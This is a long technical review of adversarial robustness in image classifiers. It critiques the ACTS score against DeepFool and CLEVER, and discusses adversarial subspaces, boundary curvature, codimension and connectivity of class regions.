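The "time" in ACTS is an amount of pixel change, not clock time or a count of steps. ACTS divides a gap in loss by a speed, which is the change in loss per unit of pixel change. In the goldfinch example, the score of 0.03 means that the surfaces should meet after a change of length 0.03 in the attack's direction, if they are flat. Computer security also has measures that use literal time, such as one in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that measures the time until an adversary succeeds.

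This makes ACTS a close relative of DeepFool, whose first step divides the gap between two logits by the length of the gradient difference. The numerators can be identical. If each loss is the negative logarithm of a class's probability, the softmax denominators cancel and the gap between two losses equals the gap between the two logits. The denominators differ because DeepFool uses the fastest possible closing speed at the picture and ACTS uses the speed in the direction the attack takes. In L2, the two are related by

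ACTS = (DeepFool's first-step distance) / cos θ

where θ is the angle between the attack's direction and the direction that closes the gap fastest. In the earlier tabby example, the gap to "red fox" was 3 and the gradient difference had length 6, so DeepFool's first step was 0.5. An attack in exactly that direction also has a time of 0.5, and one at 60 degrees to it has a time of 1.

For a network with two classes, FGSM's step matches the signs of the gradient difference exactly, so its ACTS in L-infinity equals DeepFool's first-step distance in that norm. In L2, the angle between the step and the gradient difference is about 37 degrees if the entries of the gradient difference follow a normal distribution, which makes ACTS about 1.25 times DeepFool's value. A constant factor doesn't change how the images rank. With 1,000 classes, the two measures agree less closely because the gradient of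 the loss combines the influence of many competing classes.

ACTS therefore measures attack geometry only in a limited sense, by adding the angle θ to a first-order estimate of pixel distance. The angle could show that an attack is heading in a poor direction, but a user who wants to know how close the boundary is would usually prefer DeepFool's smaller estimate.

Wang and colleagues do not specify the norm for ‖δ‖. They probably used L2, since their average scores range from 2.6 to 4.5 and an L-infinity score cannot exceed 1 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1. The choice of norm hardly affects the ranking for FGSM on images of one size, because the attack changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the L2 length is a fixed multiple of the L-infinity length.

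#### The problem with averaging over steps

Wang and colleagues say their scheme takes the curvature of the surfaces into account, but their formula for BIM and PGD uses the Jacobian at the original image for every step. It therefore averages over directions without measuring how the slopes change along the way. DeepFool, BIM and PGD all recompute the gradient at each new point.

Measuring speed with the slopes at the original picture can make BIM's later steps look worse than FGSM's single step. In a two-class network, no step within an L-infinity limit can have a higher speed at the original picture than FGSM's. BIM's average speed is therefore no higher than FGSM's, and its ACTS no lower, even when BIM needs a smaller change to succeed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the average speed has limited accuracy and rely on their experiments to show that it works.

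### The ImageNet experiment

Wang and colleagues tested three undefended networks, Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each network, they kept the images it labelled correctly, computed each image's score, and attacked the images with FGSM, BIM and PGD at budgets of 0.1/255, 0.2/255 and 0.3/255. BIM and PGD took three steps of half the budget each.

If the score works, pictures with low scores should be the ones whose labels change. To check this, Wang and colleagues drew two histograms of the scores, one for pictures whose labels the attack changed and one for pictures whose labels stayed the same. They then measured the overlap, which is the area the two histograms share divided by the total area. The overlap would be zero if every picture whose label changed had a lower score than every picture whose label stayed the same.

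On the full validation set, the overlap for ACTS ranged from 1.3% to 10.9%. The comparison with CLEVER, which is much slower, used 1,000 randomly chosen pictures. Inception v3 labelled roughly 770 of these correctly. Under FGSM at 0.1/255, the overlap was 1.56% for ACTS, or about 12 of those 770 pictures, and 14.34% for the L2 version of CLEVER, or about 110.

If a score had nothing to do with the outcome, the two histograms would have the same shape, and their overlap would equal the smaller group's share of the pictures, not 100%. This share is the baseline for judging the percentages. In the Inception v3 example, FGSM changed the labels of about 21% of the correctly labelled pictures, so the baseline is about 21%. The last two columns of the table give the baseline, calculated from the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for the full validation set.

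| Attack and network | ACTS, 0.1/255 | ACTS, 0.3/255 | L2 CLEVER, 0.1/255 | L2 CLEVER, 0.3/255 | Useless score, 0.1/255 | Useless score, 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Inception v3 | 1.6% | 5.2% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 21% | 44% |
| FGSM, ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 9.8% | 17.1% | 19.1% | 25% | 46% |
| FGSM, VGG16 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 27% | 39% |
| BIM, Inception v3 | 1.4% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29% | 48% |
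| BIM, ResNet-50 | 4.4% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 34% | 33% |
| BIM, VGG16 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 38% | 26% |
| PGD, Inception v3 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 12.0% | 11.9% | 22% | 47% |
| PGD, ResNet-50 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 26% | 35% |
| PGD, VGG16 | 1.3% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 13.8% | 28% | 31% |

ACTS had a lower overlap than either version of CLEVER in all 27 combinations of attack, network and budget. It averaged about 4.5%, against 13.6% for L2 CLEVER and 12.4% for L-infinity CLEVER. Its lead was smallest for ResNet-50 under BIM at 0.3/255, where ACTS had an overlap of 10.9% and L-infinity CLEVER had 13.3%. CLEVER still did better than a useless score in every combination, so it also helps predict which pictures will fail.

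ACTS was also roughly 2,200 to 6,600 times as fast as CLEVER. On the same graphics card, CLEVER took between 196 and 331 seconds per picture, and ACTS took between 0.04 and 0.13 seconds. Scoring all 50,000 validation pictures with CLEVER on Inception v3 would take about 190 days on one card. ACTS would take about 40 minutes for FGSM or under two hours for BIM and PGD.

### How fair is the comparison with CLEVER?

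CLEVER estimates a distance within which no attack can succeed, while ACTS predicts the outcome of one attack using that attack's own direction, so ACTS almost inevitably has an advantage in this test. A harder test would compute the scores from FGSM and check whether they predict which images are misclassified under PGD or a stronger attack such as CW, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

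CLEVER's settings are also poorly suited to the test. Wang and colleagues used the settings of Weng and colleagues, who look for the steepest slope within an L2 distance of 5. For a picture of the usual ImageNet size, an FGSM change of 0.3/255 has an L2 length of about 0.46. Slopes ten times as far away matter for a lower bound that covers the whole ball of radius 5, but have little to do with whether such a small change succeeds.

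DeepFool would have been a more informative comparison. Wang and colleagues call CLEVER the only existing method that works for deep networks on ImageNet, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already run DeepFool on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet in 2015, in under a second per picture on a cheap graphics card of the time. DeepFool's first step, which uses the same gradients as ACTS, might separate the two groups of pictures just as well, and so might the output gap without any speed. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell how much of ACTS's low overlap comes from the attack's direction.

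ACTS is computed from the attack's steps, so an evaluator has to run the attack first. One more run of the network then shows whether the attack succeeded, so the score is useful only if it predicts something else, such as the outcome at a larger budget. For FGSM it could do this with little compute, because the attack direction at the original picture doesn't depend on the budget, so one score per picture covers every budget.

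### Ranking whole networks

Wang and colleagues also average the scores over the tested pictures to rank networks. This is where their results conflict most clearly:

| Network | Average ACTS | Average CLEVER | Accuracy, unaltered | FGSM, 0.3/255 | BIM, 0.3/255 | PGD, 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4.459 | 0.370 | 71.6% | 27.7% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| Inception v3 | 3.047 | 0.215 | 77.2% | 43.1% | 36.7% | 36.3% |
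| ResNet-50 | 2.558 | 0.126 | 76.1% | 34.8% | 25.5% | 26.6% |

VGG16 is the most robust of the three networks by average score, but it has the lowest accuracy under attack in all nine combinations of attack and budget, including those shown above. Its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures does not explain this, because it also kept the smallest share of its initially correct labels in every combination. Under FGSM at 0.3/255, for instance, it kept 39%, compared with 46% for ResNet-50 and 56% for Inception v3.

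The two results could both be correct. An average depends heavily on high scores, while accuracy at a small budget depends only on how many pictures lie close to the boundary. If many pictures were very near VGG16's boundary and others were unusually far from it, VGG16 could have both the highest average and the lowest accuracy at small budgets. Its robustness-perturbation curve would then have to cross the other two at some larger budget, but Wang and colleagues give no accuracies above 0.3/255. The high scores are also the least reliable, since they come from extending a straight line a long way from the picture. Some may equal the arbitrary maximum C, so the choice of C could affect the average.

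Wang and colleagues support their ranking by citing its agreement with CLEVER and earlier work that also found VGG16 more robust. But CLEVER and their own score both divide the same output gap by an estimate of slope, so they could easily share an error. Weng and colleagues' original CLEVER results also put Inception v3 above ResNet-50 when the target is the runner-up class, but they didn't test VGG16. Neither the agreement with CLEVER nor the earlier work resolves the ranking's conflict with the accuracies in Wang and colleagues' own paper, which also warns that the distribution of scores may change dramatically with the choice of test images.

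The experiments therefore support ACTS as a fast way to rank images within one network by how easily a given attack will change their labels. An evaluator could run a slow attack only on the images with high scores, since a quick attack is probably enough for the rest. A network's average score is poor evidence that it is more robust than another network.

### Irregularities in the attacks

BIM at 0.2/255 and FGSM at 0.3/255 left exactly the same accuracy on all three networks: 43.05% for Inception v3, 34.77% for ResNet-50 and 27.71% for VGG16. The ACTS overlaps on the full validation set also match to within 0.01 percentage points. Two different attacks with different budgets are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, and the paper does not explain why they do.

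One possible cause is that BIM ran without clipping its result to the budget. Three steps of half the budget, all in the same direction, would then add up to 1.5 times the budget. BIM at 0.2/255 would make the same change as FGSM at 0.3/255, and BIM at 0.1/255 the same change as FGSM at 0.15/255. The accuracies for BIM at 0.1/255 do fall about halfway between those for FGSM at 0.1/255 and 0.2/255. But the CLEVER results don't fit this explanation. CLEVER scores don't depend on the attack, so two attacks that succeed on the same pictures should give the same overlap. For Inception v3, the L2 overlap was 17.8% for FGSM at 0.3/255 and 12.2% for BIM at 0.2/255. Either the two attacks succeeded on different pictures or one of the reported sets of figures is wrong.

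The PGD results also come from a weak version of the attack. After the random start, a pixel value may have to move up to twice the budget to reach the far limit, but three steps of half the budget each can move it only 1.5 times the budget. In eight of the nine comparisons, accuracy was higher under PGD than under BIM.

#### Attack flips

Wang and colleagues noticed that an attack sometimes succeeds on an image at a small budget but fails on it at a larger one, which they call an attack flip. With a single FGSM step, this can happen when the straight path enters a region with another label and leaves it again. The surfaces then cross twice, whereas ACTS assumes they meet once.

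Flips, which they offer as a good explanation for the low-scoring pictures that survive at larger budgets, are very rare. The most they found in any comparison was ten, for Inception v3 under BIM, out of about 38,600 correctly labelled pictures. The overlap for that network and attack at 0.3/255 was 6.26%, or roughly 2,400 pictures, so flips can explain almost none of it. Their other explanation, that the linear estimate gets worse as the change grows, is much more plausible and fits the general rise in overlap from 0.1/255 to 0.3/255.

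They also suggest that flips cast doubt on lower bounds. This doesn't follow, because a budget of 0.3/255 allows every change that a budget of 0.1/255 allows. If an attack succeeds at the smaller budget but fails at the larger one, it has failed to find an adversarial example that exists. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in FGSM, which on some datasets failed to fool a network on some images even with a very large budget.

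### Small budgets and undefended networks

The largest perturbation budget in these experiments is less than a tenth of the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet. It is also less than a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving an attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit image would round every pixel back to its original value. The attacks therefore work only on a network that accepts unrounded pixel values.

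Such small budgets make sense because undefended networks are fragile. A budget of 0.1/255 already lowered their accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, and a strong attack at 4/255 would leave too few correctly classified images to compare with the rest. But small budgets also favour a linear estimate. The overlap for ResNet-50 under FGSM had already risen from 2.4% to 9.8% by 0.3/255, and 4/255 is about 13 times that budget.

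Wang and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, although these would allow a test at 4/255 because they classify many pictures the same way after a change of that size. This gap matters because people mostly use robustness scores to judge defences, and ACTS could be badly wrong for a defence that masks gradients. With Goodfellow's staircase function in front of a network, the closing speed would be zero for almost every picture, so ACTS would give its maximum score, as CLEVER does. ACTS is more vulnerable to this problem than CLEVER because it uses the slopes at a single point.

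### Later measures of the gap

Later researchers have separated the two parts of ACTS, the output gap and the speed at which it closes. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) measure the gap throughout the attack instead of predicting it from the initial slope. They run PGD at a series of budgets and record the margin at each. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class, or zero if that difference is negative. Their metric, the adversarial hypervolume, is approximately the area under the curve of margin against perturbation size.

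Suppose two networks start with a margin of 0.8 on the same picture, and each has a minimal perturbation of length 0.5. In the first, the margin falls steadily to zero, so the area under the margin curve is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. In the second, the margin stays at 0.8 up to a length of 0.4 and then drops in a straight line to zero, so the area is 0.36. A score based on the starting slope would be about right for the first network but would rate the second as highly as possible, because its margin isn't falling at the start.

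The hypervolume takes more computation, since it needs an attack at every budget, and it also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 keeps the margin near 1 until just before the boundary, which raises the hypervolume even though no prediction changes. In ACTS, the gap and the speed increase by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, provided the attack still follows the same direction. Guo and colleagues treat accuracy under AutoAttack as the gold standard for comparing defences, and AutoAttack is a much stricter test than the one-step and three-step attacks used for the ACTS results.

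*RDI* (2025) keeps only a version of the gap. The Robustness Difference Index compares the outputs that a network produces for a set of unaltered pictures. It takes the average distance from each class's centre to the centre of all classes (InterD) and the average distance from a picture's outputs to its own class's centre (IntraD), and combines them as

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

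If InterD is 5 and IntraD is 2, the index is 0.6. Computing it requires no attack or gradients and takes, on average, a thirtieth of the time of an evaluation with PGD. *RDI* also addresses what the ACTS experiments left open by comparing the index with attack success across six or seven architectures and on adversarially trained networks. It reports a strong correlation on datasets up to the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. But the index doesn't measure how fast a pixel change moves the outputs, so two networks with equally well separated classes get the same RDI even if one needs ten times as large a change to cross from one class to another.

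## How many directions lead to an error, and the shape of the boundary

Two images can be equally far from the decision boundary and still differ greatly in how exposed they are to attack, because one may have a single direction that leads to a nearby error while the other has thousands.

Researchers describe this difference with the adversarial subspace, a set of independent directions from an image along which small changes cause an error. They usually require the directions to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another), because counting directions that are only linearly independent would be of little use. If one change goes some distance past the boundary, slight variations of it cross too, and as many of these variations can be linearly independent as the image has input values.

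### Counting orthogonal directions

Three years before the work on invariance-based examples, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, made the first direct estimate of the size of an adversarial subspace. Their most successful method, the gradient aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), treats the loss as linear around the picture. Let g be the gradient of the loss, ε the L2 budget and γ the rise in loss needed for an error. GAAS looks for the largest set of orthogonal changes that are no longer than ε and each raise the loss by at least γ. A lemma gives the size of that set:

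k = 1/α², rounded down, where α = γ / (ε · ‖g‖₂)

The number can't exceed the number of input values. (The published text prints the fraction for α upside down, but the lemma needs it in this form.)

The proof has two steps:

1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of g along k orthogonal directions add up to at most ‖g‖². Each component has to be at least α‖g‖, so k · α² is at most 1.
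2. To reach this limit, rotate a set of k orthogonal axes until g lies on the diagonal between them. The diagonal of a cube makes the same angle with each of the three edges at its corner, and in the same way g has a component of ‖g‖/√k along every axis.

The ratio γ / ‖g‖ is a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, of the same kind as DeepFool's first step. If D stands for that distance, the lemma becomes

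k ≈ (ε / D)²

A perturbation budget of ten times the distance to the decision boundary gives 100 orthogonal directions. Each is about 84 degrees from the gradient, and a perturbation along it needs the full budget to reach the boundary.

To first order, the count k gives no information beyond the distance D. At a budget of 5, a picture with D = 0.5 has 100 directions and one with D = 1 has 25, and ranking pictures by k gives the same order as ranking them by D. The count adds information only where the boundary is curved and the lemma's prediction fails.

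#### The MNIST counts

Tramèr and colleagues applied GAAS to a small fully connected network for MNIST, with a generous L2 budget of 5, equal to a change of 0.18 in each of the 784 pixel values. They found an average of 44 orthogonal adversarial directions per picture, and over 200 for the most vulnerable pictures. Random changes of length 5 drawn from the space these directions span misled the network 99% of the time. For a convolutional network, the average was 15 directions.

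The result depends heavily on the search method. An attack that used a second-order approximation of the loss found only one direction per picture, and one based on convex optimisation found 2.6. Both attacks look for a good direction first and then search at right angles to it. If the boundary is flat, the best direction is the gradient, and every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary and so never reaches it. GAAS finds many mediocre directions instead of starting with the best one.

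The 44 directions do not necessarily show that the boundary is curved. For a similar network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 to the boundary along the gradient. A flat boundary at that distance would allow (5 / 1.64)², or about nine directions. Curvature could explain the excess, but so could a minority of very fragile pictures, which raise an average of squares much more than they lower an average distance. The network used for the count was also shallower than the one used for the distance. Comparing k with (ε / D)² for each picture would show whether curvature is responsible, but the paper doesn't make this comparison. Its second-order attack is some evidence against curvature, since the best change at right angles to the gradient did not cause an error.

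#### Shared directions

About 25 of the 44 directions also misled a second network. Tramèr and colleagues argue that larger subspaces are more likely to intersect, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks. But two random 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost always meet only at a single point, so the networks' boundaries must also be similar. The paper's distance measurements support this. Along the attack direction, the boundaries of two undefended networks were on average only 0.32 apart, a fifth of the distance from the picture to the nearest error. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop an attack of length 5.

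#### Are the directions orthogonal?

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) disputes the counts. GAAS starts with orthogonal changes but then clips the altered pictures to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, which alters the changes and the angles between them. In a test on 100 pictures, no pair of clipped changes was exactly orthogonal, and the paper concludes that the dimension estimates describe ill-defined subspaces.

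Clipping is a serious problem on MNIST because most pixels are black and can't get darker, so it removes every negative change to them. The remaining changes to those pixels can only brighten them, so any two clipped changes point partly the same way. If a picture were entirely black and two perturbations had independent, normally distributed entries, clipping would reduce the angle between them from 90 degrees to about 71. Small departures from 90 degrees would hardly matter, but at 71 degrees the lemma's limit no longer applies, and a search can find more directions than the distance allows. It is therefore safer to treat the figure of 44 as a sign that errors lie in many directions than as a measurement of dimension.

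*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes a subspace from the network's structure at a given picture and deletes the part of each attack that lies in it. This reduced attack success from 28.0% to 9.2%, compared with 25.4% when a random subspace of the same dimension was deleted. The subspace clearly contains much of what makes the attacks work. But if the boundary is flat, deleting the gradient direction alone would have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the dimensions matter. Deleting part of a finished attack also reduces its success more than creating a new attack under the same restriction would, as Shirian and colleagues found when they clipped attacks they had already computed.

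### Attacks confined to a random subspace

An attacker may control only some of a network's inputs, such as one of several sensors. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, studied this case by choosing a random set of pixel values for each picture and letting PGD change only those. If the attacker can change m of n values, they found that success depends on a single quantity:

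ε · (m / n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the number in the name of the Lp norm, so q is 1 for L-infinity and 2 for L2.

A linear score explains the formula. For L-infinity, the distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A random tenth of the pixels has about a tenth of that sum, so the boundary is ten times as far away. For L2, the divisor is the square root of the sum of squared weights. A tenth of the pixels has a tenth of the squares, and the distance grows by only √10, or about 3.2. To succeed as often as an attacker who controls every value, a restricted attacker needs a larger budget:

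| Share of values the attacker can change | L-infinity budget | L2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 25% | 4× | 2× |
| 10% | 10× | 3.2× |
| 1% | 100× | 10× |

The same rule explains why random noise is weak. A single random direction is a one-dimensional subspace, so on ImageNet the L2 distance to the boundary along it is typically about √150,528 ≈ 388 times the minimal perturbation.

Godfrey and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using eight budgets and eight subspace sizes. The success rate fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of a picture's values. The curves of success against budget lay far apart for different subspace sizes, but almost coincided once they rescaled the budgets by the formula, for both L-infinity and L2. (Each curve starts at about 27% rather than zero because the count includes pictures that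 the network mislabels without an attack.) They got the same result with networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and, on MNIST, with subspaces in random directions that don't line up with individual pixels.

The agreement is good evidence for the linear explanation of adversarial examples. A rival theory, based on how volume concentrates in high-dimensional space, predicts that the size of the subspace makes no difference for L2 or L-infinity. Godfrey and colleagues do not claim to have refuted that theory, because it rests on a chain of inequalities that other approximations might change.

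The L1 norm is an exception. With p = 1, the exponent 1/q is zero, so the formula predicts that an attacker who controls fewer pixels needs no larger a budget. A linear score shows why this is nearly right. The best L1 attack puts its whole budget into the pixel with the largest weight, and a random subset usually contains a pixel with a weight almost as large. If the weights follow a normal distribution, an attacker who controls 1% of the values in an ImageNet image needs a budget only about a third larger. This correction brought the MNIST curves closer together but moved some of them too far. On the larger datasets, L1 success sometimes fell as the budget grew, which suggests a fault in the attack.

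Where the rescaled curves coincide, the result for every subspace can be read off the ordinary robustness-perturbation curve. For example, a ResNet-50 under an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on a quarter of its pixel values should keep the accuracy it has under 1/255 on all of them. A network that departs from the formula would be more interesting, because the departure would measure something other than distance to the boundary. Godfrey and colleagues tested only undefended networks and random subspaces, so we can't tell from their data whether defended networks depart from it. An attacker who chooses the subspace well can also reduce accuracy more than the formula predicts.

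### Curvature

Suppose two pictures each lie 0.4 from the boundary, and the budget is 1. If the boundary around the first picture is flat, the lemma gives (1 / 0.4)² = 6.25, or six orthogonal directions, and a change parallel to the boundary never causes an error. Around the second picture, the boundary bends toward the picture in 50 sideways directions, with a curvature of 0.8 in each. A sideways change of length t brings the picture closer to the boundary by about ½ × 0.8 × t². At t = 1 this equals 0.4, the whole distance, so each of the 50 sideways changes causes an error. The second picture therefore has 56 directions that lead to an error and the first has six, although their minimal perturbations are the same size.

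The curvature of a boundary depends on the direction in which someone measures it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), start from the nearest boundary point to a picture. They take the difference F between the logits of the two classes that meet there, and for a direction v along the boundary they compute

κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F‖)

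where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. If F is the logit of the picture's own class minus that of its rival, a negative κ means that the boundary bends toward the picture's side, as in the example above.

Fawzi and colleagues computed the curvature κ of the boundary near 1,000 pictures for two CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and strongly curved in a few, more often negatively than positively. Different pictures also shared the curved directions. The researchers extracted common directions from 100 training pictures and found that the boundary was strongly curved in the leading ones, even near pictures they had not used.

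They then took the first 200 shared directions, out of 3,072 dimensions, and compared how much of each kind of change lay within them:

| Kind of change | Share of length, LeNet | Share of length, NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two pictures | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Noise within these 200 curved directions caused far more errors than noise outside them, but these directions account for only part of an attack. The part of the attack that lies within them has 0.64 of the attack's full length. Because lengths combine by their squares, 41% of the squared length lies within the curved directions and 59% lies outside.

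Shared curvature also helps explain universal adversarial perturbations, single fixed changes that cause a network to misclassify most pictures. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, most of the squared length of such a change lies in the directions of shared curvature.

#### Flattening and robustness

Adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, though this could be a side effect. Defences that penalise curvature during ordinary training are better evidence that flattening itself helps. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite some that reach robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, with less computation.

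Suppose an error requires the loss to rise by 2, and the loss has a slope of 2 at the picture. If the loss surface has no curvature, the error is at a distance of 1. If the slope increases at a rate of 6, the loss rises by 2r + 3r² over a distance r, so the error is at a distance of about 0.55. Removing the curvature therefore nearly doubles the distance to the error, although the gradient at the picture stays the same.

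In this calculation, flattening increases the minimal perturbation, so an ordinary distance measure would detect the benefit. A flat boundary can still be unsafe. A linear classifier has no curvature, yet a change of 4/255 can shift its score by a large amount. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that how easily a picture can be attacked depends on its distance from the boundary rather than the boundary's shape, and they treat the link with curvature as a correlation found in neural networks. This fits an attacker who can find the nearest error. For a weaker attacker, the 50 extra directions in the example above would matter even at the same distance.

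Curvature is hard to measure in ReLU networks. Their logits are piecewise linear functions of the input, so the second derivatives are zero or undefined everywhere. Curvature exists only on scales larger than the linear pieces, and its value depends on the scale chosen. Fawzi and colleagues' results on small CIFAR-10 networks are also weak evidence about large, robust ImageNet transformers.

### Directions that lead away from the data

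Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. A photograph of a cat can change in pose, lighting or background, but almost any random change to its pixels produces an image no camera would record. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models the images of a class as a surface of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. The network is trained only on points on the surface, so its boundary can separate the classes there perfectly and still pass very close to the surface in some direction in which the training data do not vary.

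To test this, they placed two circles of radii 1 and 3 in a plane, one for each class, and embedded the plane in spaces of increasing dimension. The circles never changed, and a perfect boundary could always stay at a distance of 1 from both. Networks with ordinary training still became steadily less robust to FGSM and BIM attacks as the codimension rose.

They also measured the angle between FGSM changes and the directions at right angles to the data. Nearly all the angles were small, which they take as evidence that attacks lead off the surface. But in high codimension almost every direction leads off the surface, so a random change passes the same test. The last column gives the share expected for random directions:

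| Codimension | FGSM changes within 10 degrees | Random changes within 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The first two rows support the claim well, but the last two don't, because FGSM does barely better than chance at 100 and worse than chance at 500.

High codimension also makes adversarial training less effective. Such training protects a ball around each training picture, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls fill a vanishing share of the space near the data as the codimension grows. In an experiment with two parallel squares, 2 units apart, they trained a network against PGD with an L2 budget of 1. They still found errors at smaller budgets, and more easily in higher codimension. A nearest-neighbor classifier using the same 450 training points made no errors.

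Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a related effect in photographs. They compared targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, with untargeted attacks, which accept any error. On one dataset, the targeted attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of the untargeted attack at a resolution of 64, and 2.3 times at 400. On another, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. At higher resolution, the other class boundaries are therefore not as much farther away than the nearest one, and an attacker can reach more wrong classes within a given multiple of the minimal perturbation.

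#### When robustness in one norm costs robustness in another

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the best boundary for one norm can be a poor one for another. Their example has two classes on concentric spheres. For L2, the boundary furthest from both is the sphere midway between them. For L-infinity, they construct the set of points equally far from both spheres in that norm, and show that it comes much closer to the inner sphere:

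1. Start at the top of the inner sphere and place a cube on it, so that the centre of the cube's lower face touches the sphere.
2. Enlarge the cube until its upper corners touch the outer sphere.
3. The centre of the cube is now equally far from both spheres in L-infinity, so it lies on the boundary.

In many dimensions, a cube's corners are very far from its centre, so even a small cube reaches the outer sphere. If the spheres have radii of 1 and 3, the cube's centre is 0.05 above the inner sphere with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.007 above it with as many as an ImageNet image. In both cases, the sphere midway between the two is at an L2 distance of 1 from each.

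They conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, but the example doesn't establish this. In n dimensions, the two spheres come within 2/√n of each other in L-infinity, so no boundary can guarantee more than 1/√n in that norm. Any change that reaches the midway sphere has an L2 length of at least 1, so it must alter some value by at least 1/√n. The midway sphere therefore gives the best possible guarantee in both norms. The proof does show that a network trained toward their L-infinity boundary can lose nearly all its L2 robustness without gaining a better L-infinity guarantee.

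Real networks show such losses. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests on MNIST in which the L-infinity defence of Mądry and colleagues kept only 35% accuracy under L2 attacks and none under L0 attacks. In the same tests, the ABS defence kept 80% under L2 attacks but only 8% under L-infinity attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, however, the same five networks led on ImageNet under L0, L1 and L2, which suggests that the conflict is not equally strong everywhere.

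### Connected regions of constant output

Fawzi and colleagues asked whether the pictures to which a network gives the same label form one connected region or many separate pockets. They tried to join pairs of these pictures by a path along which CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, never changes its label. Their algorithm starts with a straight line between the two pictures. If the midpoint has the wrong label, the algorithm moves it by the smallest change that restores the label. It then repeats the process on each half of the path.

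The algorithm found a path for every pair, including pairs that joined an ordinary picture to an adversarial example or to altered random noise. The paths had about ten corners on average but were only around 0.01% longer than a straight line. The algorithm checked the label at closely spaced points, which doesn't rule out tiny gaps. But the regions were not convex. A random mixture of two pictures with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, and mixtures of more pictures kept it less often.

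In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) required the loss to stay low along the path, which is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same. They took two ImageNet pictures that GoogLeNet classified with very high confidence, found the point of highest loss on the straight line between the pictures, and adjusted that point until its loss was low. A path through the new point usually stayed below a loss of 0.001, except for small bumps that another round of adjustment removed.

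The straight line itself was more informative. The highest loss along the line between two real pictures of the same class had a median of 1.79, or a probability of 17% for that class. Between a real picture and an adversarial example with the same predicted label, the median was 5.99, or 0.25%. Part of this difference may come from the content of the pictures, since the first kind of pair might show two golf balls and the second a golf ball and a revolver. Even so, a detector built on these loss curves identified DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10 with 91% accuracy and CW attacks with 94%, more than any of the five methods it was compared with. On FGSM its accuracy was only 70%, while the best alternative reached nearly 100%.

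Connectedness alone is a poor candidate for a robustness score. Vrabel and colleagues also found a low-loss path in an untrained network, and a property that random networks share can't distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. They conjecture that connectedness comes from high-dimensional geometry. If small cubes fill the input space and each has a random output, cubes with similar outputs almost always form a path when the number of dimensions is large. They assume that neighbouring cubes have independent outputs, which they concede is unrealistic, so they don't present the argument as a proof.

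*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) connects this work to invariance-based adversarial examples. According to Vrabel and colleagues, it finds images that closely resemble a picture of another class, yet the network keeps the same confidence in its original answer along the whole straight line from the original picture to the new image.

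## The size of the region a network assigns to a class

The size of the region a network labels "truck" is a poor guide to how close that region is to a given picture. A large region probably has some part close to any picture, but in thousands of dimensions even a tiny region can be near almost every point.

### Errors on a sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved this for an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Jacobsen and colleagues later used the same dataset to study invariance attacks. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell the spheres apart. It then classified 20 million new points without error.

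The researchers still found errors by running PGD and moving the point back to its own sphere after every step, so its true label never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

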